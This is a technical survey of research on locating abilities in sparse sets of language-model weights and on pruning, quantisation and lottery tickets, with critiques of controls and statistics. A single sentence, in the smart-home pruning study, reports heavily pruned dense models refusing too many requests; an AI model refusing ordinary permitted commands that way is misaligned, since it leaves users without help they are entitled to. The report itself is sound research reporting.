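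The press release adds an argument about energy that is not in the preprint. It says the human brain uses few neurons for such a task, while language models use nearly all of their network. The researchers hope that future models will activate only the weights a task needs. Their experiment shows that the models do worse when a few hundred thousand weights change and all the others stay in place. It doesn't show that a model would still answer correctly with most of its other weights switched off, which saving energy this way would require.

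## Whether a mask isolates one ability

Changing a few hundred thousand weights can make a model fail a task even if those weights don't store the ability, just as cutting a radio's power cable stops music that isn't stored in the cable. A high saliency score shows only that the model's predictions are sensitive to a weight. An ability depends on a weight if changing the weight makes the ability fail. Saying that the weight stores the ability is a much stronger claim, because it places the information or computation behind the correct answers in that weight and not elsewhere.

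The theory-of-mind experiment is good evidence that the models needed the selected weights to do well on the stories. But accuracy also fell on the control stories, so the experiment is poor evidence that the weights store theory of mind. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes a search with a higher standard. The attention heads and neurons it looks for must be necessary, sufficient and specific for one fact in one kind of task. Roughly, a set is sufficient if the ability survives without the other components, and specific if removing the set leaves other abilities intact.

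### Tests of the stronger claims

A control task should be about as hard as the task of interest, and hard in the same way. Suppose a perturbation slightly damages a model in general, causing a fatal error at 2% of the tokens it writes. A 100-token mathematics solution then has a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) of containing no fatal error, while a one-token answer to a reading question has a 98% chance. The model appears to have lost its ability to do mathematics but kept its ability to read, although the damage is the same at every token. Perplexity would barely change, because lowering the probability of each correct token by 2% raises perplexity by only about 2%.

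Even with a well-matched control, one task may be more fragile than the other. A second mask of the same size can rule this out. If one mask harms mathematics and spares reading, and the other does the reverse, fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists apply the same reasoning to brain injuries and call the pattern a double dissociation.

The researcher should also fix the mask size in advance, or choose it on one set of questions and report results on another. The mask should contain mostly the same weights when it is recomputed from new calibration data for the same ability. This test is easier to pass when both samples come from a single dataset, because they share a format as well as an ability.

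Restoring weights can also help test whether a mask isolates one ability. If only the mask was damaged, restoring all of it repairs the model by construction. A more informative test damages a much larger set of weights that includes the mask, then restores only the mask. If one ability returns while the others stay broken, and restoring a random set of the same size does nothing, the case that the mask has a specific role is much stronger.

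### Math Neurosurgery

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, tried to isolate the weights a model uses for mathematical reasoning. They scored each weight with Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the norm of its inputs, and added up the scores over many texts. They did this on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and on a general dataset, either MMLU or the reading-comprehension test RACE. In each layer, they then subtracted the general mask from the mathematics mask, as in the theory-of-mind study.

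A weight's size is the same in its mathematics score and its general-text score, so only its inputs make the two scores differ. Weights with the highest scores therefore tend to rank near the top for both datasets and are excluded from the selection. Many of the remaining weights are close to the cut-off, just above it for mathematics and just below it for general text. Moving the cut-off from 5% to 15% may select a largely different set, which makes it hard to identify a single set of mathematics weights in a model.

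The researchers tested five models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In all of them, zeroing the masks almost eliminated correct answers on GSM8K, while accuracy on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as with random masks of the same size. Without the subtraction, zeroing the highest-scoring weights ruined the other tasks as well, because those weights were important in general. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the masks contained 1.5% to 1.8% of the weights, or roughly 20 million, about a hundred times as many as the theory-of-mind mask for the much larger Llama-3-8B.

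Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, reused the method and published results for every mask size. The table shows their relative changes converted into accuracy on the English tests, with RACE as the general dataset. It lists the shares before subtraction.

| Model | Test | Intact | Top 0.1% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GSM8K | 34.0% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
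| | RACE | 37.9% | 37.6% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 73.5% | 64.5% | 2.0% |
| | RACE | 41.4% | 39.9% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 76.5% | 25.8% | 1.5% |
| | RACE | 44.8% | 43.5% | 42.7% |

These differences are far too large to come from choosing a favourable mask size. But RACE is a weak control. Guessing would score 25%, so these models have little accuracy to lose, and the questions are multiple choice, while GSM8K requires a written solution. A small general fault at each token could therefore produce much of the pattern in the table.

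Some evidence counts against that explanation. Christ and colleagues report that masks computed on GSM8K also removed performance on MathQA, a multiple-choice test, though small models may have scored little better than guessing on it even before masking. In their sample outputs, the damaged Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct still answered reading and knowledge questions coherently, and only its mathematics solution was incoherent. A stronger control would use puzzles without numbers that take as many written steps as GSM8K problems and that the intact model solves equally often.

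The damage was less specific when MMLU was the general dataset. In the smallest model, Shomali and colleagues found that a mask based on the top 5% lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.8% to about 33%. This is a relative loss of 27.5%, but the model lost about 60% of its margin over guessing.

The format of the answer also affects scores on GSM8K itself. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing weights from the top hundred-thousandth raised accuracy from 73.5% to 87.7% under strict scoring, which requires a fixed wording, but only from 81.5% to 85.3% under flexible scoring, which accepts any suitable number in the output. Shomali and colleagues read the outputs and attribute most of the gain to shorter solutions in the requested format, so a mask selected for mathematics had changed how the model presented its answers.

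#### The gains from rescaling

If zeroing the weights hurts a model's mathematical ability, strengthening them might improve it. Christ and colleagues multiplied the selected weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8-billion-weight model. In relative terms, accuracy rose by 4–17% on GSM8K (3 to 6 percentage points) and by 5–35% on MATH, a harder set of problems. Results on RACE and MMLU stayed about the same. Random rescaling also helped in some cases, but not consistently.

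The evidence for these gains is much weaker than the evidence for the losses. The GSM8K test used 200 problems, so a gain of 3 to 6 points means 6 to 12 more correct answers. The researchers tried eight mask shares and several scale factors and reported the best result. If rescaling changed 20 of the 200 answers at random, each equally likely to improve or worsen, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the best of eight independent attempts would gain about 3 points on average. The researchers did average over five calibration samples, but these produced nearly identical masks. One reason to believe the gains is that every scale factor they tried raised GSM8K accuracy at least slightly.

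Shomali and colleagues found relative gains of up to 9.7% in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but changes of only −1.4% to 2.4% in larger models. The successful cases mostly corrected arithmetic slips and left the line of reasoning unchanged. Zeroing weights from the top millionth in the 1B model also raised GSM8K accuracy by 9.7%, as much as the best strengthening did, so an improvement after rescaling doesn't prove that the selected weights held mathematical skill.

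#### Stability and fresh questions

Math Neurosurgery does better on the remaining tests. Christ and colleagues calibrated on GSM8K's training questions and measured accuracy on its separate test questions. About 95% of the selected weights were the same for two random calibration sets of at least 100 samples each. The score makes this overlap likely, since only the input norms vary between sets. A query matrix in Llama-3.2-1B has about 4 million weights but only 2,048 input norms, and their averages over 100 texts should be fairly steady.

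The masks also carried over to mathematics datasets not used for calibration. Scores on most general tests held up, although one of them, the dialogue test MuTual, provides no evidence because the models scored at chance whichever weights the researchers zeroed. Calibrating on MATH instead of GSM8K gave similar deletion results, so the masks are unlikely to capture only the peculiarities of one dataset. They may still reflect the skill of writing long solutions, which both datasets require, rather than mathematics.

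### Overlap between masks

Translating the calibration questions is a harder test of stability, because the mathematics stays the same while the words change. Shomali and colleagues computed masks in English, German, French and Hindi. The masks overlapped partially, and most in the middle layers. The French and German masks generally overlapped most, and the English and Hindi masks overlapped little. The English masks were the largest, which lowers their measured overlap with the others, because overlap is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either.

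The overlap in most layers was well above what random masks would share, but that baseline is only about 0.5% for masks made from the top 1%. Two masks for different languages would exceed it even if the model had no mathematics weights, because both scores include the size of the same weights. Masks for two subjects unrelated to mathematics, each computed in two languages, would give a better baseline.

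*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares masks that select the channels whose activations differ most between two related models. Masks for mathematics and science in the same language overlapped more than masks for different languages did. Such masks seem to depend on the language of the calibration text at least as much as on its subject.

In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) come closest to a full double dissociation. They looked for MLP neurons in three models that were much more active on one kind of text than on others. Before choosing the masks, they excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity, because zeroing those would have harmed performance on every kind of text. For each kind of text, they then zeroed 2% of all neurons and measured the damage beyond that done by a random mask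 of the same size.

The masks for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code each affected almost only the kind of text they were meant for. On that text, loss rose by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 more than with a random mask, depending on the model. On the other three kinds of text, the average difference from a random mask was between −0.06 and 0.01. In Mistral-7B, the Chinese mask raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 and on English by 0.013. The masks had almost no neurons in common. The researchers reported results for six sizes.

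Masks for academic subjects were somewhat specific, but far less so than masks for languages. No neuron had more than 60% of its activity in one of four subject groups, although a simple classifier could identify the group from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. The model therefore carried information about the subject without having a separate set of neurons for it. The researchers call the pattern of damage flat, which is slightly too strong, since masks lowered accuracy on their own subject by 12 to 18 percentage points more than random masks did, and on other subjects by 3 to 8 points.

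Armstrong and colleagues also tested every language and code mask on GSM8K:

| Neurons zeroed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

The code mask did the most damage in all three models, even though the problems are in English. So a mask can look specific to one ability until it is tested on another task. If the researchers had measured only loss on the four kinds of text, "code neurons" would have seemed an adequate name. These neurons may contribute to mathematical reasoning, as the researchers conclude, or they may handle digits and symbols that code and mathematics share. A test of copying numbers without calculation could help distinguish these explanations.

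The paper proposes that separate neurons form only for kinds of training data that use different tokens, as Chinese and English do. Biology and physics share most of their tokens. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training models on differently divided data. Their score also favours neurons that respond to particular vocabulary, and a score based on each neuron's effect might find more specialisation by subject.

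Researchers have linked safety-related behaviour to sparse sets of weights as well, and those claims need the same tests.

### When gradients and ablation disagree

All these tests start from a mask, so a score that misses the important components limits what they can find. *The Gradient-Causal Gap* (Ye, February 2026) compared gradients with the results of ablation, which means disabling part of the network and measuring the loss in performance. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort sequences of numbers between 1 and 99, with ten training runs for each task. Each model had four layers and 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLPs).

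Ye trained the models on sequences of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer ones, choosing a length where the model still got between 20% and 75% right. For each component, he computed the average size of the gradient over 50 batches and the drop in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.73 for reversal but only 0.32 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.11 to 0.73 across runs.

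Ye classified a component as misjudged if its rank by gradient and its rank by ablation effect differed by at least six places. A "Hidden Hero" has a low gradient but a large effect when ablated, and a "Gradient Bloat" has a high gradient but little effect. Over ten runs, the reversal task produced 7 Heroes and 17 Bloats, and the sorting task produced 33 and 36. Two unrelated rankings of 20 components would produce about 52 of each in ten runs, so the gradient carried some information even for sorting.

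In one sorting run, ablating two Heroes lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 33.0%, while ablating two Bloats raised it to 68.5%. These are the paper's most prominent figures, but they come from the run with the lowest correlation. The drop from ablating Heroes is also partly a result of how Ye identifies them, which is by their large effect when ablated. In the reversal run that Ye reports, ablating Bloats lowered accuracy from 35.5% to 8.5%, so their high gradients did reflect their importance in that run.

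In the paper's detailed results for sorting sequences of the original lengths, removing Bloats raised accuracy in five of nine runs, lowered it by 3 to 6 points in three, and lowered it by 39 points in one. These results don't support the paper's description of removal as a coin flip between harmless and catastrophic. One large drop in nine runs still makes the method risky, but it hardly establishes two distinct kinds of Bloat.

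The experiment tests gradient size for whole components, which differs from Fisher information for single weights. The gradient measure also covers 16 times as many weights for an MLP as for an attention head, so it doesn't compare them on equal terms. Ye acknowledges that the gap may not persist in large models. The result is best taken as showing that gradients and ablation can disagree even in a network small enough to test every component.

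### Why redundancy and interactions defeat a diagonal score

Simple circuits can produce both of Ye's kinds of error. Let $h$ be the strength of the signal for the correct answer, where 1 is full strength, and let two weights $a$ and $b$ both equal 1. If the model's raw score for the answer is proportional to $h$, the Fisher information of each weight is proportional to the square of the slope of $h$ with respect to that weight.

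| Arrangement | $h$ | Slopes of $a$, $b$ | $h$ without $a$ | $h$ without $b$ | $h$ without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | $\min(1, 2a)$ | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundant | $\min(1, a+b)$ | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | $a + b\max(0, 1-2a)$ | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both required | $ab$ | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the saturated circuit, $a$ is a Hidden Hero. Its signal is stronger than necessary, so a small change to it has no effect, but the circuit cannot produce the answer without it. In the backup circuit, $a$ resembles a Gradient Bloat, because a small change to it matters but $b$ compensates when $a$ is removed. Ablating one weight at a time corrects both errors but still fails for the redundant pair, where removing either weight has no effect unless the other is also missing. When both weights are required, adding their separate effects counts the same loss twice.

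The usual way to improve a diagonal score is to add the Fisher entries for pairs of weights. That works for small interactions, but not for the saturated or redundant circuits, where every slope is zero and so is the whole matrix. It also doesn't reveal the backup, because the slope of $b$ is zero until $a$ falls below half of its trained value. The joint collapse of four critical units in small Llama models shows that large networks can behave much like the redundant pair.

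Redundancy also makes subtracting masks unreliable. Suppose a model needs either weight $a$ or weight $b$ for general text, but needs both for a mathematics task. Both weights score zero on general text and high on mathematics, so they stay in the mask and look specific to mathematics. But zeroing them together damages both abilities.

A large mask has too many pairs of weights to test them all, but researchers can test random subsets of it. Shomali and colleagues zeroed increasing portions of their mathematics masks, drawing three random subsets at each size. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share zeroed, with little variation between subsets. Larger models showed similar trends. These results are evidence against both a single critical weight and a sharp threshold like that of the four units. They suggest that many weights each contribute a little, which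 is equally consistent with a broad loss of signal and with a store of mathematical knowledge.

### Tracing a computation through activations

A different approach is to ask what information a model uses at each step and test the answer by changing that information. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does this with stories about characters' beliefs. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. An earlier version of the paper reports that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.7% of such questions correctly when the story didn't mention whether the characters could see each other, and 99% when it did.

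The researchers ran the model on two related stories. In the second, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. They copied an internal vector at the final token, where the model is about to answer, from the second run into the first. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the vector contained the answer itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer".

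Beer is not the correct answer for either story. The answer "beer" makes sense if the vector at that stage contains only a reference to the first drink, which was tea in one story and beer in the other. A nonspecific disturbance would be very unlikely to produce "beer" so reliably. Zeroing the weights in a mask offers no comparable check, because any wrong answer counts as damage.

Prakash and colleagues used a series of such swaps to reconstruct a process they call a lookback. The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. In layers 20 to 34, the marks for characters and objects are at their own tokens. In layers 33 to 38, each drink's token also holds the marks of the character and object that go with it. At the final token, the model answers the question by using the marks for "Carla" and "cup" to find the matching drink's mark. Between layers 52 and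 56, it uses that mark to look back and retrieve the drink itself.

If the story states that one character can see the other, a further lookback adds what the observed character did. Copying vectors from a story with visibility into one without it changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink. Copying only the visibility sentence's vectors was enough in layers 10 to 23, as was copying only those of the question and answer after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets were copied. The researchers explain that a reference and its target have to match, so changing only one breaks the link. Disturbing one location at a time would have missed this step.

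Each experiment used 80 short stories with a fixed structure, all of which the model had answered correctly. The researchers report that the account also holds for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and a second set of stories. Because each story had only two characters, they couldn't determine exactly what the visibility lookback retrieves. They explain the computation but didn't identify the weights that carry out each step.

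This process may not be specific to beliefs. When the characters can't see each other, the model mainly has to match a person and an object to a drink, as it would for many questions about a text. If the smaller models in the theory-of-mind study answer in a similar way, damaging their attention should also harm performance on the control stories, as it did. Repeating the swaps in a model before and after perturbing the weights in its theory-of-mind mask would show which step fails, and whether the same step fails for questions that don't involve beliefs.

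## Pruning and lottery tickets

Engineers prune a language model by deleting some of its weights, which makes it smaller and faster. They can often delete half of the weights with little loss in performance. Yet deleting a single weight can ruin the same model, because some weights affect its output far more than others.

Consider a toy network with 1,000 weights. Deleting any one of 990 cheap weights raises the loss by 0.001, while deleting any one of the other ten raises it by 10. If the costs simply add up, the totals are:

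| Weights deleted | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| The 500 cheapest | 0.5 |
| All 990 cheap ones | 0.99 |
| One of the ten expensive ones | 10 |
| 500 at random | about 50 on average |

Deleting 99% of this network's weights would raise the loss a tenth as much as deleting one sensitive weight. Pruning starts at the bottom of a ranking, which is easier than searching for sensitive weights at the top. The order of the low-scoring weights hardly matters as long as the ten sensitive ones are kept. The usual estimate of how much a deletion raises the loss also works best for weights with low scores.

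In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) deleted half of the weights in LLaMA-7B's layers, more than three billion, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. Yu and colleagues deleted only one weight, the model's super weight, and average accuracy on a different set of tests halved.

Removing several weights from a real network can do more harm than the sum of their individual effects, because a weight may be dispensable only while others can compensate for its absence. Pruning therefore tends to do little harm up to some point and a great deal beyond it.

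### From Optimal Brain Surgeon to Wanda

The simplest pruning method deletes the smallest weights. It works well on many image classifiers but fails badly on large language models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) used it to delete half of the weights in Meta's OPT-175B, and perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000. Better methods take a weight's inputs into account, and some also adjust the remaining weights after each deletion to compensate.

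Optimal Brain Surgeon, the 1992 method of Hassibi and Stork, introduced the repair. After deleting weight $m$, it changes all the remaining weights by

$$\delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $H^{-1}_{:,m}$ is column $m$ of its inverse. Suppose that an output is the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 1. The inputs have a mean square of 1 and nearly always move together, so that their average product is 0.9. Deleting the second weight alone causes a mean squared error of 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises the first weight to 1.9, which cuts the error to 0.19.

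The difficulty is computing the inverse, since inverting a matrix for $n$ weights takes on the order of $n^3$ steps. Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, estimate the inverse efficiently instead. Each of $N$ examples contributes the products of its own slopes, $g_kg_k^\top$, to the empirical Fisher matrix. An old formula, the Woodbury identity, gives the new inverse after each contribution:

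$$F_k^{-1} = F_{k-1}^{-1} - \frac{F_{k-1}^{-1}\,g_k\,g_k^\top F_{k-1}^{-1}}{N + g_k^\top F_{k-1}^{-1}g_k}$$

WoodFisher computes the inverse of the Fisher matrix by starting from a simple matrix whose inverse is known and adding the examples one at a time, so it never has to invert a large matrix. It clearly outperformed popular methods for pruning in a single step. But for a model with $n$ weights, the full inverse has $n^2$ entries, which is far too many for a language model.

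SparseGPT avoids this problem by giving up on the model's loss. It takes one weight matrix $W$ at a time, runs calibration text through the model to get the matrix's inputs $X$, and looks for a sparse matrix $\hat W$ that keeps the outputs nearly the same:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert WX - \hat WX\rVert^2$$

Each row of $W$ produces a separate output, so each can be treated as a separate, smaller problem. For a Llama-3-8B query matrix, each problem has 4,096 weights instead of 8 billion. The error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula is exact. All rows share the same second derivatives, $XX^\top$, because they receive the same inputs.

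The rows of a weight matrix can no longer share one inverse Hessian once they lose different weights. SparseGPT works through the columns from left to right, and after each deletion it adjusts only the weights further to the right in that row. Every row can then use the same sequence of inverses. The adjustments compensate slightly less well for the deleted weights, but the method cuts the computation by a factor of about the matrix's width, which is in the thousands. Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B in about four hours on one GPU. With half its weights removed, the model had a perplexity of 8.21, slightly better than before pruning.

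Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, simplifies the calculation further by ignoring interactions between inputs. The error from deleting a weight is then $w_{ij}^2\lVert x_j\rVert^2$, and Wanda uses the square root of this error as the weight's score. It leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and its scores can be 300 times faster to compute than SparseGPT's. Sun and colleagues compare Wanda to Optimal Brain Damage, the diagonal method from 1989, applied to each output separately and using the error in that output instead of the model's loss.

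Wanda also deletes the same share of weights from every row. This consistently improved results on language models, but not on image classifiers, even though an extra restriction ought to hurt. One reason for the improvement may be that neither Wanda nor SparseGPT measures how much the later layers depend on an output, so their scores for different rows are not really comparable.

The table shows average accuracy on the seven tests after deleting half of the weights:

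| Model | Intact | Smallest weights | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 67.3% | 67.0% |

By these results, repairing the remaining weights seems hardly worthwhile. Harder tests change the picture. Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026), in *SpenseGPT*, pruned the MLP matrices of Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They deleted two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that current graphics processors can exploit:

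| Test | Intact | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 75.6% | 68.9% | 6.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.5% | 53.7% | 15.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.5% | 75.4% | 49.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60.2% | 43.1% | 3.8% |

LLaMA-65B, pruned in the same pattern, had scored 62.6% with SparseGPT and 62.8% with Wanda on the 2023 tests. The experiments also differ in model and calibration text, so the kind of test may not explain the whole difference. But Seed-OSS-36B, a model from another family, showed the same result, scoring 75.6% on AIME after SparseGPT and 0% after Wanda. Random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score of 15.5% suggests that the model often gave no usable answer.

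### How far current models can be pruned

In 2023, Jaiswal and colleagues introduced the term essential sparsity. They found that deleting the smallest weights in one step, without retraining, does little harm up to a threshold, beyond which performance collapses. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* puts their threshold at 30–50% of the weights. Up to that threshold, the simple method did as well as compute-intensive searches for lottery tickets.

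How many weights are "essential" depends heavily on the pruning method, not only on the model. When Frantar and Alistarh deleted the smallest weights, OPT-175B tolerated a loss of about 10% and BLOOM-176B about 30%. With SparseGPT, OPT-175B tolerated up to 60% and BLOOM-176B about 50%.

Retraining moves the threshold much further. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, alternate between deleting weights and training the rest. They rank all the weights in the model by the deletion cost, using the running average of squared gradients from the Adam optimiser in place of Fisher information. They delete quickly at first and more slowly later, so that halfway through the pruning schedule they have made 87.5% of the deletions. The table compares their method, BEST, with SparseGPT on LLaMA-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 when intact:

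| Weights deleted | SparseGPT | SparseGPT, then retraining | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| 99% | not measurable | 35.5 | 19.7 |

Retraining also makes the choice of weights less important. At 70% sparsity, deleting the smallest weights gave a perplexity of 44,000, compared with 70 for Wanda and 26 for SparseGPT. After retraining on 524 million tokens, their perplexities were 7.7, 8.1 and 7.7, respectively. Many different sets of surviving weights can evidently perform nearly as well as each other after retraining. At 99% sparsity, the choice still matters a great deal even after retraining.

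Jang and colleagues also compared scores on OPT-125M, a much smaller model. When they ranked weights across the whole model and deleted 90% of them, perplexity was 43.8 with the Fisher-type deletion score, 54.3 with the weight times its gradient, and 54.8 with magnitude. Ranking within each layer instead improved the magnitude result to 47.6 and slightly worsened the Fisher-type result to 44.5. This is good evidence that a Fisher-type score is comparable between parts of a model when choosing weights to delete, but it doesn't show how well the score ranks the most critical weights.

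Perplexity makes the heavily pruned models look better than they are. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 76.4% with 70% of its weights deleted, 50.8% with 95% deleted and 42.2% with 99% deleted, where guessing would score about 25%. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that generated answers suffer more, and report that their pruned models are only slightly better than small ordinary models with a similar number of weights. A network that works after losing 99% of its weights is therefore weak evidence that those weights did nothing, because so much retraining may have turned the remaining 1% into little more than a good small model.

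Larger models usually tolerate pruning better. Frantar and Alistarh found this for OPT, and *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports it for Qwen3. Pruning by 20% reduced average accuracy from 72.1% to 71.1% in the 32-billion-weight model and from 65.4% to 63.0% in the 4-billion-weight model. Pruning by 50% reduced it to 66.5% and 47.6%, respectively.

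Whether the deleted weights are scattered or in whole blocks also matters. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), models still reasoned coherently after losing 20% of their weights, chosen individually, but removing one or two entire layers, at most 7% of the weights, did much more harm. This may be because deleting a block removes any important weights inside it. If the toy network's ten large-effect weights are scattered at random, a block of 100 weights has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one, while a method that selects weights individually can keep all ten.

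### Which abilities fail first

Using fewer experts affects factual recall and reasoning differently. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) lowered the number of experts used per token in nine models that divide their MLPs into experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally uses eight. With six, it kept 97.5% of its original score on knowledge questions and a larger share of its score on mathematics and code. With two, it kept 60.4% of its knowledge score but only 13.5% of its score on mathematics and code.

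So as damage increases, knowledge declines gradually, while the ability to produce long solutions holds up under mild damage and then drops sharply. The paper attributes this to errors building up, because each step of a solution becomes context for the next. This fits the earlier arithmetic on small faults at each token.

A poor choice of weights to prune can also destroy much of a model's factual knowledge. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of pruning about 43% of Qwen3-8B's weights. One method deleted four of every eight consecutive weights, after which the model answered 1.3% of a set of factual questions correctly. When another language model decided how much to prune from each layer, the pruned model answered 25.2% correctly. The share of weights deleted is therefore a poor predictor of how many facts a model will lose.

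Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, looked at how reasoning fails. They pruned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with SparseGPT and gave it hard mathematics problems that the intact model had solved:

| Outcome | 50% deleted | 60% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| No answer within 16,384 tokens | 3.8% | 16.8% |

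Nearly all the extra failures were responses that never ended. At 60%, the model had already stated the correct answer in 41% of the unfinished responses, typically about an eighth of the way through, but then kept going over its work, often in a loop. On competition problems, allowing four times as many tokens barely raised accuracy.

To test whether the pruned model could still detect when to stop, the researchers fed it the intact model's solutions. The model with 60% of its weights deleted gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability of 92% at the point where the intact model had stopped reasoning. With 70% deleted, the probability was only 4%. Moderate pruning seems to make the model less likely to reach a stopping point, while heavier pruning also damages its ability to identify one.

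The researchers then added a fixed vector to the residual stream, calculated from the difference between continuations that ended and those that didn't. This made several pruned models finish more often and raised their accuracy without changing any weights. The models must therefore have lost some accuracy on problems that their remaining weights could still solve. But most of the unfinished responses at 60% had not reached the right answer. The high accuracy of the finished responses may also be partly a selection effect, because a damaged model is more likely to finish the easier problems.

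Other studies found milder forms of the same problem. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost only 1.9 points on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, but its reasoning doubled from an average of 386 tokens to 799. It lost 14 points on the much harder AIME. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) describes models specialised in mathematics that gave the correct answer and then got stuck. Their performance fell much faster once pruning passed about 15–20%.

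Pruned models can also fail at mathematics for reasons other than failing to stop. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested models on plain arithmetic, which needs no long answer. Removing whole layers, a quarter of them in most models, reduced average accuracy to 29%, and fine-tuning did not fully restore it. Removing layers therefore seems to destroy part of the computation itself.

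Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When*, pruned and fine-tuned four models, then tested them on commands for household devices. The models got details of a command wrong before they misidentified the general kind of action it called for. Dense models tolerated only a little pruning before their performance fell sharply, while mixture-of-experts models tolerated much more. Heavy pruning also made the dense models refuse too many requests.

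### Rounding instead of deleting

Quantisation uses sensitivity in much the same way. A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values, so the program has to round it. If weight $i$ becomes $q_i$, the diagonal Fisher approximation predicts total damage of

$$\tfrac12\sum_i F_{ii}\,(w_i-q_i)^2.$$

SqueezeLLM, the compression method that Yu and colleagues examined for super weights, chooses the available values to keep this sum small. Suppose weights of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30 must share one value, and their Fisher scores are 1, 1 and 100. Their plain average, 0.173, would give a predicted damage of 0.81. Weighting the average by Fisher score gives 0.296 and lowers the predicted damage to 0.035. The two insensitive weights move further from their original values, but their low Fisher scores keep the added damage small.

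SqueezeLLM represents weights most precisely where errors would increase the loss most. Fisher information is better suited to rounding weights than to deleting them, because a rounding error depends mainly on the spacing of the available values, not on the size of the weight.

Pruning and quantisation also work together, because deleting the weights that matter least leaves more bits for the others. Deleting half of the weights and storing the rest in 4 bits takes an average of 2 bits per weight, plus 1 bit to record whether each weight was deleted, for a total of 3. Frantar and Alistarh compared this with storing every weight in 3 bits. On OPT-175B, the combination gave a lower perplexity (8.29) than the 3-bit version (8.68).

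### The lottery ticket hypothesis

A trained network can work with only a tenth of its weights, but sparse networks trained from the start usually learn more slowly and end up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018) found in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that this depends on the sparse network's initial weights.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, in no more training steps. This subnetwork is called a winning ticket because its starting weights happen to suit its connections. In symbols, there is a mask $m$, a list of zeros and ones with few ones, such that training from $m\odot w_0$ works as well as training from $w_0$, where $w_0$ is the list of starting weights and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

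The search for a ticket takes five steps:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy.
2. Train it.
3. Prune it by deleting the smallest weights that remain, for example 20% of them.
4. Rewind the survivors to their saved values.
5. Retrain the smaller network, then return to step 3.

Frankle and Carbin first tried this on a 266,000-weight network that recognizes handwritten digits. With 21.1% of the weights left, the pruned network reached its best validation loss in 38% fewer steps than the full network. With 13.5% left, its accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's. Its performance fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights remained, after about 15 rounds of pruning.

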